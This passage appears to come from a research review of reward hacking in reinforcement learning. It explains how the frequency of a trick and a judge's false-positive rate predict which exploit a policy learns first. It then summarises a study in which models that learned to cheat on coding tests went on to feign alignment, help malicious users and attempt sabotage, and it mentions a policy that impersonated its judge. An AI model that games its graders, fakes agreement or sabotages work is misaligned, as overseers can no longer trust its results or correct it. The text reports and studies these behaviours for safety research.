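A trick earns about N × p̂ × FPR rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, p̂ is how often the starting policy produces the trick, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in only 0.3% of answers but is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7, so the policy should learn the first trick sooner.

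The researchers tested 14 kinds of text and seven judges in 36 training runs. In 12 of those runs the policy began to exploit the judge, and ranking the tricks by exposure had identified the first one it used in all 12. Ranking by the judge's false-positive rate alone identified it in six, and ranking by the policy's own habits alone identified it in two. In five runs, the first trick ranked highest on exposure, which is the product of these two factors, but not on either factor alone. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the first trick correctly in nine.

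A judge's overall accuracy did not predict which tricks a policy would exploit. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the AUC for this prediction was 0.974 using exposure, 0.937 using the false-positive rate and 0.379 using accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing. The policy exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. This agrees with Shang and colleagues' theory, in which an error does little harm for a limited time if the policy almost never writes the misjudged answer.

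Doubling a trick's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, and in the main runs the policy never came to exploit a trick with an exposure below 1.92. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom earn a reward and GRPO therefore gives an accepted trick about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy problems. Zhou and others had found that judges are least reliable on problems where the policy mostly fails. The larger advantage means that each of the judge's mistakes on those problems also has more influence on the policy.

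The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the policy's earlier fine-tuning data. Without this, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers and learned none within 300 steps. The planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in a later test. The method also covers only errors that the developer already knows to look for. It predicts which trick comes first, but in several runs a trick that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first.

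Subtler biases are harder to assess this way. A policy may already write in the style its judge favors, so its exposure is high from the start. But GRPO cancels out any bonus that every answer to a prompt receives. The risk comes from features that vary between the policy's answers to the same prompt, such as how confident they sound. An audit would need to measure how often each feature occurs and how much it changes the judge's score when quality is equal. Yang and colleagues attempted this kind of comparison for self-preference.

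### From exploiting a grader to wider misbehaviour

The harm may extend beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, feign agreement with its developers' goals and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, none of which the training had rewarded.

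Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic work. Preventing the cheating avoided this wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also avoided it, even though the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came from learning to do something the model treated as forbidden, rather than from the exploit alone.

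Automated tests, not an AI judge, did the grading in those environments. The experiment therefore shows that a verifiable reward can also have dangerous loopholes, but not that exploiting an AI judge has the same effect. Impersonating the judge, as Kenton and colleagues' policy did, seems closer to deliberate cheating than gradually adopting phrases the judge overrates, and the two may carry different risks.
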